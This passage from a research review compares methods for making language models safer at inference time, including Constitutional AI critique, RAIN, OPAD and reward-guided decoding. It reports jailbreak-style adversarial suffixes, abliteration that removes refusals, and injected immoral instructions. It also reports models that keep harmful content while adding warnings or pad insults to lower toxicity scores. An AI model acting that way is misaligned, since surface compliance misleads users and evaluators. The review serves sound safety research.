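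This method uses only one round, because the model sees all the relevant articles at once. The researchers compared it with four rounds of critique and revision in the style of Constitutional AI, without the training that follows in the original method. They used 1,000 messages that disguise a harmful request, because blunt requests no longer worked on recent models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies separately. The table gives the percentage they found harmful.

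| Model | Judge | First reply | Constitutional AI, four rounds | Statutory AI, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-5 | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 42.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 |

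These figures measure harm, unlike Reflect's violation rates, and both procedures reduced it substantially. Statutory AI was also faster, with the average time per message falling from 101 to 44 seconds for Gemini, from 71 to 32 for Mistral and from 151 to 48 for Qwen.

It is less clear that the law caused the improvement. The rewrite prompt in Statutory AI forbids anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context", which is a common disguise for harmful requests. The Constitutional AI prompts date from 2022, before most such disguises were in use. Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted the messages for all three models, so a stronger model helped Mistral identify what was wrong with a message. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the name of the theme would work as well as the text of the articles. Prompts with the same rewrite instruction but no law would have been a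 useful further control.

The choice of messages also helped Statutory AI. The researchers excluded messages that fitted none of the five themes, roughly a fifth of the dataset, including sexually explicit content and false accounts of historical events. Constitutional AI's general principles could still apply to these messages, but none of Statutory AI's articles would.

A procedure can also reach a low rate of harm by refusing too much. The judges were supposed to mark down replies that were merely evasive, but for every model and judge, the share of replies that passed and the share still harmful add up to exactly 100 percent, so the pass rate adds no information about usefulness. The experiment also did not include a set of ordinary questions to measure unnecessary refusals. The researchers found some early outputs overly strict and almost rude, so they added an instruction to be kind.

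### Small models that can no longer refuse

Most commercial models have had safety training, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the critique. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried to remove the influence of that training. They suppressed refusals in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights using abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

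The two models based on Meta's Llama improved most. One of them, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length, produced no harmful rewrites in several of the six categories of harm. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem, but then kept the harmful content and added a warning.

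Abliteration may explain these differences better than model family does. The technique barely affected the Llama models on other tests, but Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, where guessing would give about 50. After abliteration, it answered "no" almost every time the test asked whether an action was wrong. Yet it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that the model still had the knowledge but failed to apply it in an open-ended critique, so a different prompt might have helped.

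The comparison between the two Llama models is more informative because they share a base model and abliteration left both largely intact. The one trained to reason reduced harm more, and did so more consistently. This suggests that reasoning improves critiques, but one pair of models and 15 requests per category are too few to establish it.

### What an instruction to be fair changes inside the model

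Llama 3.1's warnings resemble a pattern in research on moral self-correction, in which a model makes its answers less biased or toxic when prompted to. Most of this research studies intrinsic self-correction, where the model relies on its own judgement and gets no outside information about its answer.

Ganguli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 with instructions as short as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." They concluded that the ability appears in models with at least 22 billion weights, as Liu, Mao and colleagues recount in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024). But Liu and colleagues got clear improvements from a version of Mistral with 7 billion weights and no safety training.

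One of their tests, BBQ, contains questions that invite a stereotype but can't be answered from the text. A passage might mention a grandfather and his grandson and then ask which of them was struggling with a phone, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The instruction helped on these questions, but all of the improvement came in the first round, when the instruction sits next to the question and the model hasn't yet written anything to correct. For multiple-choice questions about bias, "self-correction" is therefore mostly prompting with a stated principle, which is the baseline that Reflect has to beat. Further rounds did help in a different test, RealToxicity, where the model continues a text that invites offensive language.

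Liu and colleagues then looked at the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained a small classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic comments and used what it had learned to score the hidden states from 0 to 2, where lower is better. In the later layers, the best score with repeated instructions was about 0.98 and the worst was 1.03. For the bias questions, they based the scoring on ten biased statements and again found only a slight shift. They propose that moral self-correction is superficial, because the model finds a shortcut to an acceptable answer while its internal representation of the text stays much the same.

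The outputs on RealToxicity fit this description better than the internal measurements do. In one draft, the model wrote that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had called an opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The second version kept the phrase and added that many people considered the remark toxic and that she had apologised. The third kept all of this and added a sentence about the effect on her team and the sport. Of 300 such prompts, 87 percent produced a similar sequence. Adding mild sentences around an insult can lower the toxicity score of the whole text without removing the insult. The model also had no source for its claim that Solo had apologised, which was not in the draft.

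Another experiment by the same researchers shows a weakness in the evidence from hidden states. When the prompt included the correct answer, the model got every question right, but its hidden states still registered bias. The prompt still contained the stereotyped situation, so some resemblance to a biased statement was probably unavoidable. Since the measure barely moves even when all the answers are correct, it is weak evidence of whether a correction was genuine. However, a classifier could use small differences in hidden states between two instructions to predict, with 88 to 98 percent accuracy, whether the second would fix an answer that the first had got wrong.

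### Better answers without recognising worse ones

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked whether models can tell their better answers from their worse ones. They reasoned that if moral self-correction were innate, a model should be sensitive to moral differences between its own outputs. They first confirmed that self-correction improves the outputs. On BBQ questions about age, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 58.6 percent of the time without an instruction, 87.0 percent with one and 99.3 percent when it also wrote out its reasoning.

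For the toxicity task, the researchers drew two replies at random from the same series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity, so it must have made some improvements that it could not recognise. On BBQ, they asked the model to name the group that the question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined, it did worse when the conversation included the self-correction.

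Comparing two replies may be too demanding a test. Mistral's average toxicity score was only 0.053 before correction and 0.043 after, and two versions of the same text can be nearly identical. On this task, the model also made clearly better choices after the self-correction conversation than when asked a plain question, which is evidence against the view that it learns nothing from the conversation.

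Even so, the finding raises doubts about procedures like Reflect, where a rewrite depends on the model noticing a fault. Checking for a missing joke is simpler than ranking two similar paragraphs by toxicity, which takes fine judgement. Self-critique will probably work better with principles that require visible features than with principles that require the model to be a little less offensive.

The same paper tested external feedback, or information about the answer from outside the model. A stronger model, DeepSeek-chat, commented on Mistral's answers without giving its own. This reduced the toxicity score to 0.022, about half the score Mistral reached alone. When Mistral also wrote out its reasoning, the score was 0.029. The researchers found that this reasoning influenced the final answer more than the feedback did. They conclude that models use feedback poorly, partly because removing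 the feedback from the prompt made little difference to the hidden states. The toxicity scores suggest a milder conclusion, since feedback worked better than the bare instruction on all 12 tasks in the comparison.

### Why repeated instructions stop helping

Any gains from repeating a helpful instruction level off. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated instructions for five or ten rounds on six tasks, two of which involved images. Performance on multiple-choice tasks typically settled after the first round, and toxicity settled after about six. The team had already reported largely the same experiments in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024), so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

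Their explanation treats the model as if it were in one of two states, a moral "concept" or an immoral one, which the text so far makes more or less likely. If x is everything in the prompt, y the reply and c the concept, then

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) × p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) × p(immoral | x).

In an invented example, a reply is harmless with probability 0.95 under the moral concept and 0.4 under the immoral one. If both concepts are equally likely, the reply is harmless with probability 0.675. An instruction that raises the probability of the moral concept to 0.9 brings this to 0.895. A second instruction that raises it to 0.99 brings the probability of a harmless reply only to about 0.945, and further instructions cannot bring it above 0.95. The example shows why the first instruction can produce most of the improvement.

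The researchers also measured uncertainty, which for free text means sampling several replies and checking how much they differ in meaning. The replies became more alike from round to round. To connect this with the concepts, the team trained a simple classifier on the change in hidden states between two rounds, which predicted with 83 percent accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall. They describe the relationship as causal, but the prediction only shows that the two change together. Part of the convergence may also occur because each round's prompt contains all the earlier replies, and a model is likely to produce another similar reply when its prompt already contains several. Nor does convergence show that the replies are good, because a model can settle just as firmly on a wrong answer.

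In another experiment, the team inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise normal sequence. The hidden states immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the earlier moral instructions. The paper calls the moral concept "irreversible", but this holds only while the instructions don't conflict.

### Whether a shallow change is enough

If a model's reply no longer assumes that a grandfather can't work a phone, the user gets a fair answer even if the bias is still present in some layer of the model. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they describe moral self-correction as effective despite being superficial. Companies already accept something similar when they use a system prompt to steer a model without changing its weights.

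The argument works best when the output is a choice, because an unbiased choice contains no trace of the rejected one. It fails for the Hope Solo text and for Llama 3.1's warnings, where the shallowness is visible in the reply itself. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can skip the warning and read the instructions. In those cases, checking the output alone would find the fault if the check looked for the harmful passage and did not only score the tone of the whole reply.

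A shallow change is also riskier when other people can add text to the conversation. In the experiment with immoral instructions, a later message quickly undid the effect of earlier ones on the hidden states. If a program runs the critique after the user's last message, as Reflect does, no later message can undo the critique before the reply is sent. However, the user's message is still in the prompt during the critique, and *Reflect* leaves to future research how well the procedure resists deliberate attacks in that message.

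## Self-evaluation while the text is being generated

Reflect and the other procedures described so far check a reply only after the model has finished a draft, when the opening words have already influenced the rest. A reply about bank robbery that begins "First, pick a quiet branch" will probably continue as advice. A program can also intervene when the reply is only a few words long, but it then needs a signal of which continuation is better. For this signal, researchers have used the model's own verdict on the text so far, the change in its probabilities when it reads a principle, and the score of a separately trained model.

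### RAIN: judge, rewind, continue

*RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference; Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's own judgments to guide a search. Before committing to the next few tokens, the program explores several continuations and prompts the model to judge whether they are harmful. It stores the continuations as a tree, where the root is the request plus the text committed so far and each branch is a short stretch of tokens.

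1. Sample several candidate stretches from the root and record the probability of each.
2. From the root, keep following the branch with the highest selection score until the branch ends.
3. Ask the model whether the reply up to that point is harmful.
4. Use the verdict to update the value of every stretch on the path.
5. Sample new stretches to extend that branch, rewind to the root and go back to step 2.
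6. Stop when the most-visited first stretch has a high enough value, after a minimum number of searches, or when the search budget runs out. Add that stretch to the reply permanently and start again from there.

The program rewinds after every self-evaluation, whether the result is good or bad. A bad result lowers the value of the current path, so the next pass is likely to take a different path.

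The model gives its verdict by answering a multiple-choice question, where "harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. Because a model may favour option A regardless of what the option says, the program also asks the question with the options swapped and averages the two scores. The value v of a stretch of text is the average score of all the explored texts that begin with it. For example, "Robbing is" gets the average of the scores for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense".

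The selection score is

v + c × p × √N / (1 + n),

where p is the probability the model gave the stretch, n is how often the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to it and its alternatives. The second term favours probable stretches that the search has rarely tried. Li and colleagues set c, the weight of that term, to 2.

Suppose stretches A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program tries A first because it is the most probable, and the model judges it harmful. A's selection score is now −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.4. B and C still have a value of zero, so their scores are 0.6 and 0.2, and the next pass tries B. If the model judges B harmless, B's score rises to about 1.42, compared with −0.15 for A and 0.28 for C, and the search continues from B. If the model then judges B's continuations harmful, B's average value falls and the search tries C.

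In the full method, the score for one stretch of text also partly changes the values of others with similar meanings. If "To rob a bank" gets a bad score, "For robbing" loses some value too.

### What RAIN achieved in 2023

Li and colleagues tested RAIN mainly on Meta's early LLaMA models, most of which had no safety training. They used requests from the HH dataset, many of which try to provoke harmful replies. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmless. The third column is for a method in which the model wrote 500 complete replies and picked the one it judged best. The last column shows how often the model's verdicts on harm agreed with GPT-4's.

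| Model | One ordinary reply | Best of 500, chosen by the model | RAIN | Accuracy of the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 52 |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 81 |

The gain was much larger for the model that could judge its own text well. LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights was right 98 percent of the time, while verdicts from models with 7 billion weights were barely better than guesses. Li and colleagues argue that even a small advantage over guessing is useful. Because the search averages many verdicts, such an advantage could explain the small models' five-point gains.

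They attribute the poor result of the 500 samples to the huge number of possible replies, which random sampling cannot cover. The scoring may be another reason. A verdict averaged over two orders of the options can only be −1, 0 or +1. If they used this verdict to choose among the 500 replies, many must have tied for first place, and more samples could not have separated them. Finer scoring might have made better use of the samples, so the comparison is weak evidence that searching within a reply is better than choosing among complete ones.

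Ten human raters confirmed the improvement on LLaMA-2 13B, judging 96.6 percent of its replies harmless with RAIN and 89.5 percent without. RAIN also helped with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which did have safety training, answered truthfully 74.1 percent of the time with RAIN and 69.2 percent without, and its answers remained about equally informative.

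The researchers also attacked Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, by adding strings of text optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. On the version with 33 billion weights, the attacks succeeded 94 percent of the time without RAIN and 19 percent with it. On the version with 7 billion weights, RAIN reduced the rate only from 86 to 72 percent. Li and colleagues make no claim about attackers who design their strings to get past RAIN.

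On LLaMA 30B, RAIN was about as harmless as versions of the model trained on human or AI feedback. The published comparisons include neither a prompt that simply asks for harmless replies nor critique and revision of a finished draft. Omitting the prompt is more serious because RAIN's question to the model names harm as the thing to avoid, and work on moral self-correction suggests that stating the goal can by itself produce much of the improvement.

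RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, from 3.78 times for LLaMA-2 70B to 4.36 times for LLaMA 30B. Safer models needed less extra time. RAIN required far less computation than generating 500 samples, but its overhead was similar to Reflect's token use.

### Amplifying a principle

A model that is poor at judging its own text may still write differently when its prompt includes a principle. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, OPAD, that uses this effect. OPAD computes the probabilities for each next token twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without, then raises the probability of tokens that the principle made more likely.

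Let π(v) be the probability of token v without the principle and π_c(v) its probability with the principle. The core of the method is

p(v) ∝ π_c(v) × (π_c(v) / π(v))^(1/β),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting β controls the strength. With a very large β, the output is nearly the same as with the principle in the prompt, and a smaller β exaggerates the principle's effect.

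In an invented example, the principle tells the model to answer as a poet, and only three words can start the reply.

| First word | Without principle | With principle | OPAD, β = 2 | OPAD, β = 1 | OPAD, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| It | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | <0.01 |
| Ah | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

At β = 1, "Ah" scores 0.30 × (0.30/0.05) = 1.8. "The" and "It" score about 0.43 and 0.09, so "Ah" gets a probability of 1.8/2.32, or 0.78. When the principle is only added to the prompt, greedy decoding still picks "The", because "Ah" becomes six times as likely but is still not the most likely token. OPAD picks "Ah" at all three settings.

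Zhu and colleagues' full formula also multiplies by the corresponding ratio for the previous token. As printed, that factor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out in the rescaling. But they report that including it raised OPAD's win rate over the plain principle prompt from 30.3 to 35.8 percent on one model and from 30.3 to 38.3 percent on another. Their program may therefore compute something slightly different from the published formula.

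OPAD depends on two conditions. The model must already have the knowledge or ability to answer the request, because otherwise it needs training. It must also follow the principle only partly, or not at all, when simply told to, because otherwise there is little left to amplify. The mathematical argument for OPAD also requires that the model's ordinary output be far from what people want, that the principle describe what they want, and that any text the model might write with the principle also be possible without it.

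Under these conditions, Zhu and colleagues use movement away from the model's ordinary output as a proxy for movement towards the preferred output. This proxy is imperfect because text can differ from a poor reply without being good. In one set of comparisons, OPAD won 55.5 percent and lost 7.3 percent at β = 2, but won 39.0 percent and lost 48.8 percent at β = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues also warn that strict adherence can make the output formulaic.

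### Which baselines OPAD beats

The main experiments used Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The two general tasks were conversations from HH-RLHF and summaries of online posts. The other tasks asked for a role, such as an experienced researcher or a talk show host, or a style, such as sarcasm. GPT-4 Turbo compared OPAD's output with each baseline's on 400 examples per dataset. Each cell below gives OPAD's margin on the general tasks, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For example, on Vicuna's summaries, OPAD won 34.8 percent of comparisons against the principle prompt and lost 26.3 percent, a margin of 8.5 points. The rest were ties. A negative number means the baseline won more often.

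| Baseline | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral | Conversations, Vicuna | Conversations, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 31.3 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Principle in the prompt | 8.5 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 34.5 | 28.5 | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| Self-contrastive decoding | 7.2 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Linear alignment | 9.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Best of 16 | 1.5 | −7.0 | −11.0 | 3.7 |

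OPAD beat all three forms of prompting on both tasks and both models. Its advantage over the principle prompt was clearest on conversations. On summaries the advantage was 8 or 9 points, about twice the standard error with 400 comparisons. Best-of-N, using a reward model trained on the same kinds of data as the tests, did best against OPAD, winning two of four matchups. Against models trained on preferences, OPAD won more often than it lost in seven of eight matchups, though one of these was nearly a tie.

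Zhu and colleagues did not compare OPAD with any self-correction procedure, including critique and revision or RAIN, which they mention among earlier work. Their results therefore show that OPAD can improve on a prompt containing the principle, but not whether it improves on critique and revision.

Like OPAD, self-contrastive decoding and linear alignment compare the model's output with and without the principle. Self-contrastive decoding adds a multiple of the difference between the two probabilities, whereas OPAD uses their ratio. OPAD nearly tied with self-contrastive decoding on Mistral's summaries and tied exactly with linear alignment on Mistral's conversations. Comparing the two sets of probabilities may therefore matter more than the precise formula.

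The gains over the principle prompt were larger when the principle was a role. In a test with Llama-3-70B as the judge, OPAD won 56.0 percent of comparisons and lost 7.5 percent on Vicuna-7B. The gap was smaller on the larger Vicuna-33B, where OPAD won 39.5 percent and lost 12.5 percent. On the much smaller Pythia-2.8B, OPAD lost slightly more often than it won against the request alone, which fits the condition that the model must already have the ability. On conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, which already had extensive preference training, OPAD won 19.5 percent and lost 16.5 percent against the principle prompt.

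For the roles, the judge was told to choose the reply that better fitted the role, whether or not it was more accurate or useful. For the general tasks, the judge's instructions repeated much of the principle's content. Like Reflect's violation rates, OPAD's win rates are therefore mostly evidence that the method makes a model follow instructions more closely.

OPAD roughly doubled the time per token, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds on Vicuna, because each token needs two passes through the model. Memory use hardly changed.

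### Guidance from a trained scorer

OPAD only helps if the model responds well to the principle. If a principle about toxicity makes the model put polite sentences around an insult, OPAD may just add more of them. A reward model, by contrast, adds information from outside the language model, because it was trained on people's comparisons of real replies.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, let a reward model guide the choice of each token. For the text so far x and a candidate token v, the score is

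s(v) = LM(v | x) + w × r(x, v),

where LM is the language model's own score, r is the reward model's score for the text with v added, and w is a weight. The program looks only at the most probable tokens, usually ten, and either takes the one with the highest combined score or samples among them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same rule with LM as the logarithm of the probability, which means that the program multiplies each token's ordinary probability by exp(w × r). OPAD also multiplies a probability by a correction, but it gets the correction from the model's reaction to a principle.

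Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on preferred replies from HH-RLHF and used ARGS to guide it. The average reward rose by 19.56 percent compared with greedy decoding, but the scores came from the same reward model that guided the choices. GPT-4 rated the ARGS replies at least as good as the greedy ones in 64.33 percent of cases. The figure was about 55 percent against two ordinary sampling methods, and since it includes ties, ARGS may have lost as often as it won. Weighting the reward too heavily made the replies less coherent and eventually lowered even the reward. ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding in one test with a small model.

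The scorer in these methods is sometimes called a critic, as in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023). This kind of critic is a trained model that shifts the token probabilities without writing any criticism.

By 2026, some methods had stopped using a separate reward model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model after preference training with the same model just before that training, and picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor. This rule alone would favour strange tokens, since a token that went from 0.0001 to 0.001 has become ten times as likely. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the trained model's top choice. The formula is close to OPAD's, but uses the effect of training in place of the effect of the principle.

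In a study with 40 human raters and a small Llama model, people preferred the method's replies to the trained model's greedy ones in 58.7 percent of comparisons, and to the best of two samples in 73.5 percent. The 502 judgements were spread across four baselines, so the first figure is not far beyond what chance could produce. The evidence from GPT-4 Turbo is stronger, as it preferred the method to greedy decoding in 75.2 percent of 805 cases on OLMo-2-13B, an open model. Like OPAD, the method needs two passes per token. Its results were mixed on models trained with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

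*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses a separate reward model to score the text. It uses that model's gradients to find tokens that steer the text toward a higher reward, and inserts them at only a few positions.

### Judging an unfinished text

Token-level guidance has to evaluate unfinished text, and an opening such as "Robbing a bank is" could lead to a warning or a recommendation. Reward models are usually trained on complete replies, and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) finds that using them to score partial replies leads to suboptimal continuations. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trained reward models to score partial and complete replies more consistently. Even then, consistency was only a little over 55 percent after 5 tokens and about 65 percent after 50.

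RAIN partly avoids the problem because it explores possible continuations and averages their evaluations. This is one reason it takes longer than OPAD, which doesn't evaluate the text. Reward-guided methods can also score larger pieces of text. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) generate several versions of each block of text and keep the highest-scoring one. Their preferred schedule generates more versions of the early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 for four successive blocks.

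They compared this schedule with best-of-N on eight models, giving both methods a compute budget equivalent to 30 complete samples. On HH-RLHF, the blockwise search had a higher win rate against the models' ordinary replies than best-of-N did on all eight models, by 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. It did not always do better on mathematics. For Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K, its win rate was 19.1 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for best-of-N.

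Quamar and colleagues also measured how reward scores change as a reply grows. The scores of alternative blocks varied most at the start, and the variance had fallen by more than 75 percent by the fourth block. The correlation between the partial score and the final one was lowest at the start and rose with each block. The choice of opening therefore seems to make the most difference when the partial score is least able to predict the final one.

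The best time to intervene also depends on the principle. A refusal or a poetic tone usually begins in the first sentence, so guidance during generation can establish it early. But if the principle is "include a historical parallel", a partial reply without one may not have reached it yet. Reflect can check the whole reply and add the parallel if it is missing. Whole-reply revision can also remove a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last, whereas RAIN cannot change text it has committed to. However, a token-level method lets the user start reading before the reply is complete.

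### Access and explanations

OPAD needs token probabilities from the model, with and without the principle. ARGS needs the model's scores for the most likely tokens and a reward score for each candidate. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, identifies these repeated calls to the reward model as a major computational burden. RAIN needs the probabilities of the stretches of text it samples and has to make the model continue from a partial reply. Berdoz and colleagues' method needs the model from both before and after preference training, and a developer may not have released the earlier version. Researchers can do all this with open models, but often not through a commercial interface, where critique and revision still works.

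Most of these methods also leave no explanation a person could read. OPAD and ARGS produce only numbers for each token, and RAIN records which stretches the model judged harmful, but not why. An engineer can compare the numbers to find out why a reply changed, but this is harder than reading a paragraph. The lack of a written explanation may matter less than it seems, since Constitutional AI's experiments showed that a good revision can follow a mistaken critique. OPAD's numbers, by contrast, directly affect the choice of each token.

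Written critiques can also guide a reply before it is complete. In *Dancing with Critiques* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model criticises five candidates for each reasoning step before choosing one. Llama-3.3-70B solved 54.5 percent of 198 graduate-level science questions this way, compared with 51.5 percent when it took a vote over five complete solutions. The difference is about six questions, and the critiques took considerably more computation than the vote.

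## Critical questions and argument graphs

When a model writes a critique in ordinary prose, no set rules determine what counts as a fault or how much each fault matters. Some researchers have looked for stricter procedures in argumentation theory, the study of how people justify and dispute claims. The theory provides ways to break an argument into parts, questions for testing it, and rules for determining which arguments can be accepted when several conflict.

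### Parts, questions and attacks

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) uses his example of a man named Harry. The claim is that Harry is British, and the data is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant, which connects the data to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens, and its backing is the nationality law of the time. The qualifier "presumably" marks the claim as uncertain. The rebuttal is a possible exception, such as Harry having given up his nationality. People often leave the warrant unstated, so a critic who checks only where Harry was born would miss a change in the law.

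The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that usually work but sometimes fail. One scheme is the argument from expert opinion, where someone concludes that a claim is probably true because an expert says it is. Each scheme has its own critical questions. For expert opinion, these include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. A cardiologist's advice about shares, for example, would fail the first question. The conclusion is provisional, and whoever made the argument has to withdraw it if a critical question has no good answer.

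Phan Minh Dung's frameworks, from 1995, ignore what arguments say and record only which ones attack which. Take three arguments about a museum:

- A: The museum is open today, because its website lists Monday opening hours.
- B: The museum is closed today, because it is a public holiday.
- C: Today is not a public holiday, because the holiday is next Monday.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is acceptable. B is not, because an acceptable argument attacks it. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so A is acceptable too. A program can find the acceptable arguments by starting with every argument that has no attackers, adding every argument that the current set defends, and repeating until nothing changes. Here the set grows from {C} to {C, A}. Dung called the final set the grounded extension.

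Sometimes this set is empty. Without C, if A and B attacked each other, neither would have an unattacked defender. The program can then look for preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that have no internal conflict and defend all their members. There would be two, {A} and {B}, and the framework gives no reason to choose between them. If C were missing and only B attacked, B would win and the visitor would stay at home, because the rules can only use the arguments someone has entered.

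### Eight questions about a plan

Critical-Questions-of-Thought uses critical questions to check a model's reasoning before it answers. Castagna and colleagues assume that a model's reasoning, like Harry's nationality, is provisional, and they wrote eight questions that cover Toulmin's parts. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model plans how to answer the user's question, dividing its reasoning into premises and conclusions. It does not answer yet.
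2. The model answers the eight critical questions about its plan.
3. If the plan passes at least seven questions, the program continues. Otherwise it goes back to step 1. After five rounds the pass mark drops to five questions out of eight, and after ten rounds the program continues with the latest plan regardless.
4. The model follows the plan and answers the user.

Two of the questions are whether the premises are clearly defined and whether evidence or accepted facts support them. Three are whether the reasoning connects premises to conclusions logically, whether those connections are valid, and whether the reasoning avoids fallacies. The last three are whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the reasoning fits established knowledge, and whether the conclusion is plausible.

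All eight questions count equally, so a plan whose conclusion does not follow from its premises can still pass if the model answers the other seven in its favor. If step 3 is only a count, the procedure takes three model calls when the first plan passes and 21 when none does.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table compares ordinary answers, answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and answers with the critical questions.

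| Model | Reasoning: ordinary | Step by step | Critical questions | Mathematics: ordinary | Step by step | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| GPT-4o | 8.30 | 8.20 | 8.45 | 9.50 | 8.95 | 9.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.45 | 8.25 | 8.90 | 8.75 | 8.85 | 9.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.05 | 7.50 | 8.40 | 8.95 | 9.35 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B | 6.75 | 7.70 | 7.30 | 8.75 | 8.55 | 9.15 |

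Castagna and colleagues report an average improvement of about 5 percent, with better scores in 18 of 20 comparisons and a tie in one. This consistency is more convincing than any single result, because each score averages only 20 answers. GPT-4o's gain on reasoning, for example, was three points in total across 20 answers. Four of the five models also did worse on reasoning with the step-by-step instruction than without it, which made that baseline easier to beat. The researchers suspect that these models had already learned to reason in their own way during training.

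GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested. It does not seem to have favoured itself, since its own gains were among the smallest. But the researchers intervened in some of the scoring. They asked for scores repeatedly until the same one had come up three times, and they prompted the judge again when it marked an answer down for being long or misread the reference answer. That can bias the results if the person prompting knows which method produced the answer.

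The researchers also ran the two open models, Llama and Nemotron, with the plan but without the critical questions. Llama's reasoning score rose from 8.05 to 8.30 with the plan alone and to 8.40 when the questions were added. Its mathematics score rose from 8.95 to 9.25 and then to 9.55. Nemotron's scores rose from 6.75 to 6.85 and then to 7.30 on reasoning, and from 8.75 to 9.00 and then to 9.15 on mathematics. The full procedure scored highest in all four cases, but the plan alone accounted for at least half of the improvement in three of them.

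The rest of the improvement may come from the questions or from the extra attempts. When a plan fails, the model starts again instead of repairing it. The procedure therefore resembles best-of-N with the critical questions as the scorer, except that a plan has to reach a pass mark rather than rank highest. Castagna and colleagues observed no correct replies that the ordinary model would never have produced. Separating the two explanations would require letting the model write the same number of plans without the questions and choosing among them in some other way.

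### Questions that fit the argument

The eight questions apply to any piece of reasoning, whereas Walton's depend on the kind of argument. The general questions are therefore easy to use but less likely to expose a specific mistake. To answer "Are the logical connections valid?", the model has to judge the argument as a whole, but with "Is this cardiologist an expert on shares?" it can check one possible flaw. The eight questions also cover only logic, so a harmful plan, such as one for a burglary, could pass them all if it were carefully reasoned.

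Researchers who get models to write critical questions generally want specific ones. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) asked models for questions about arguments in debates and then filtered the results by hand. The faults it lists include questions that introduce new topics, attack a position the speaker does not hold, or could be asked of any argument. By the last criterion, all eight questions in Critical-Questions-of-Thought would be too general.

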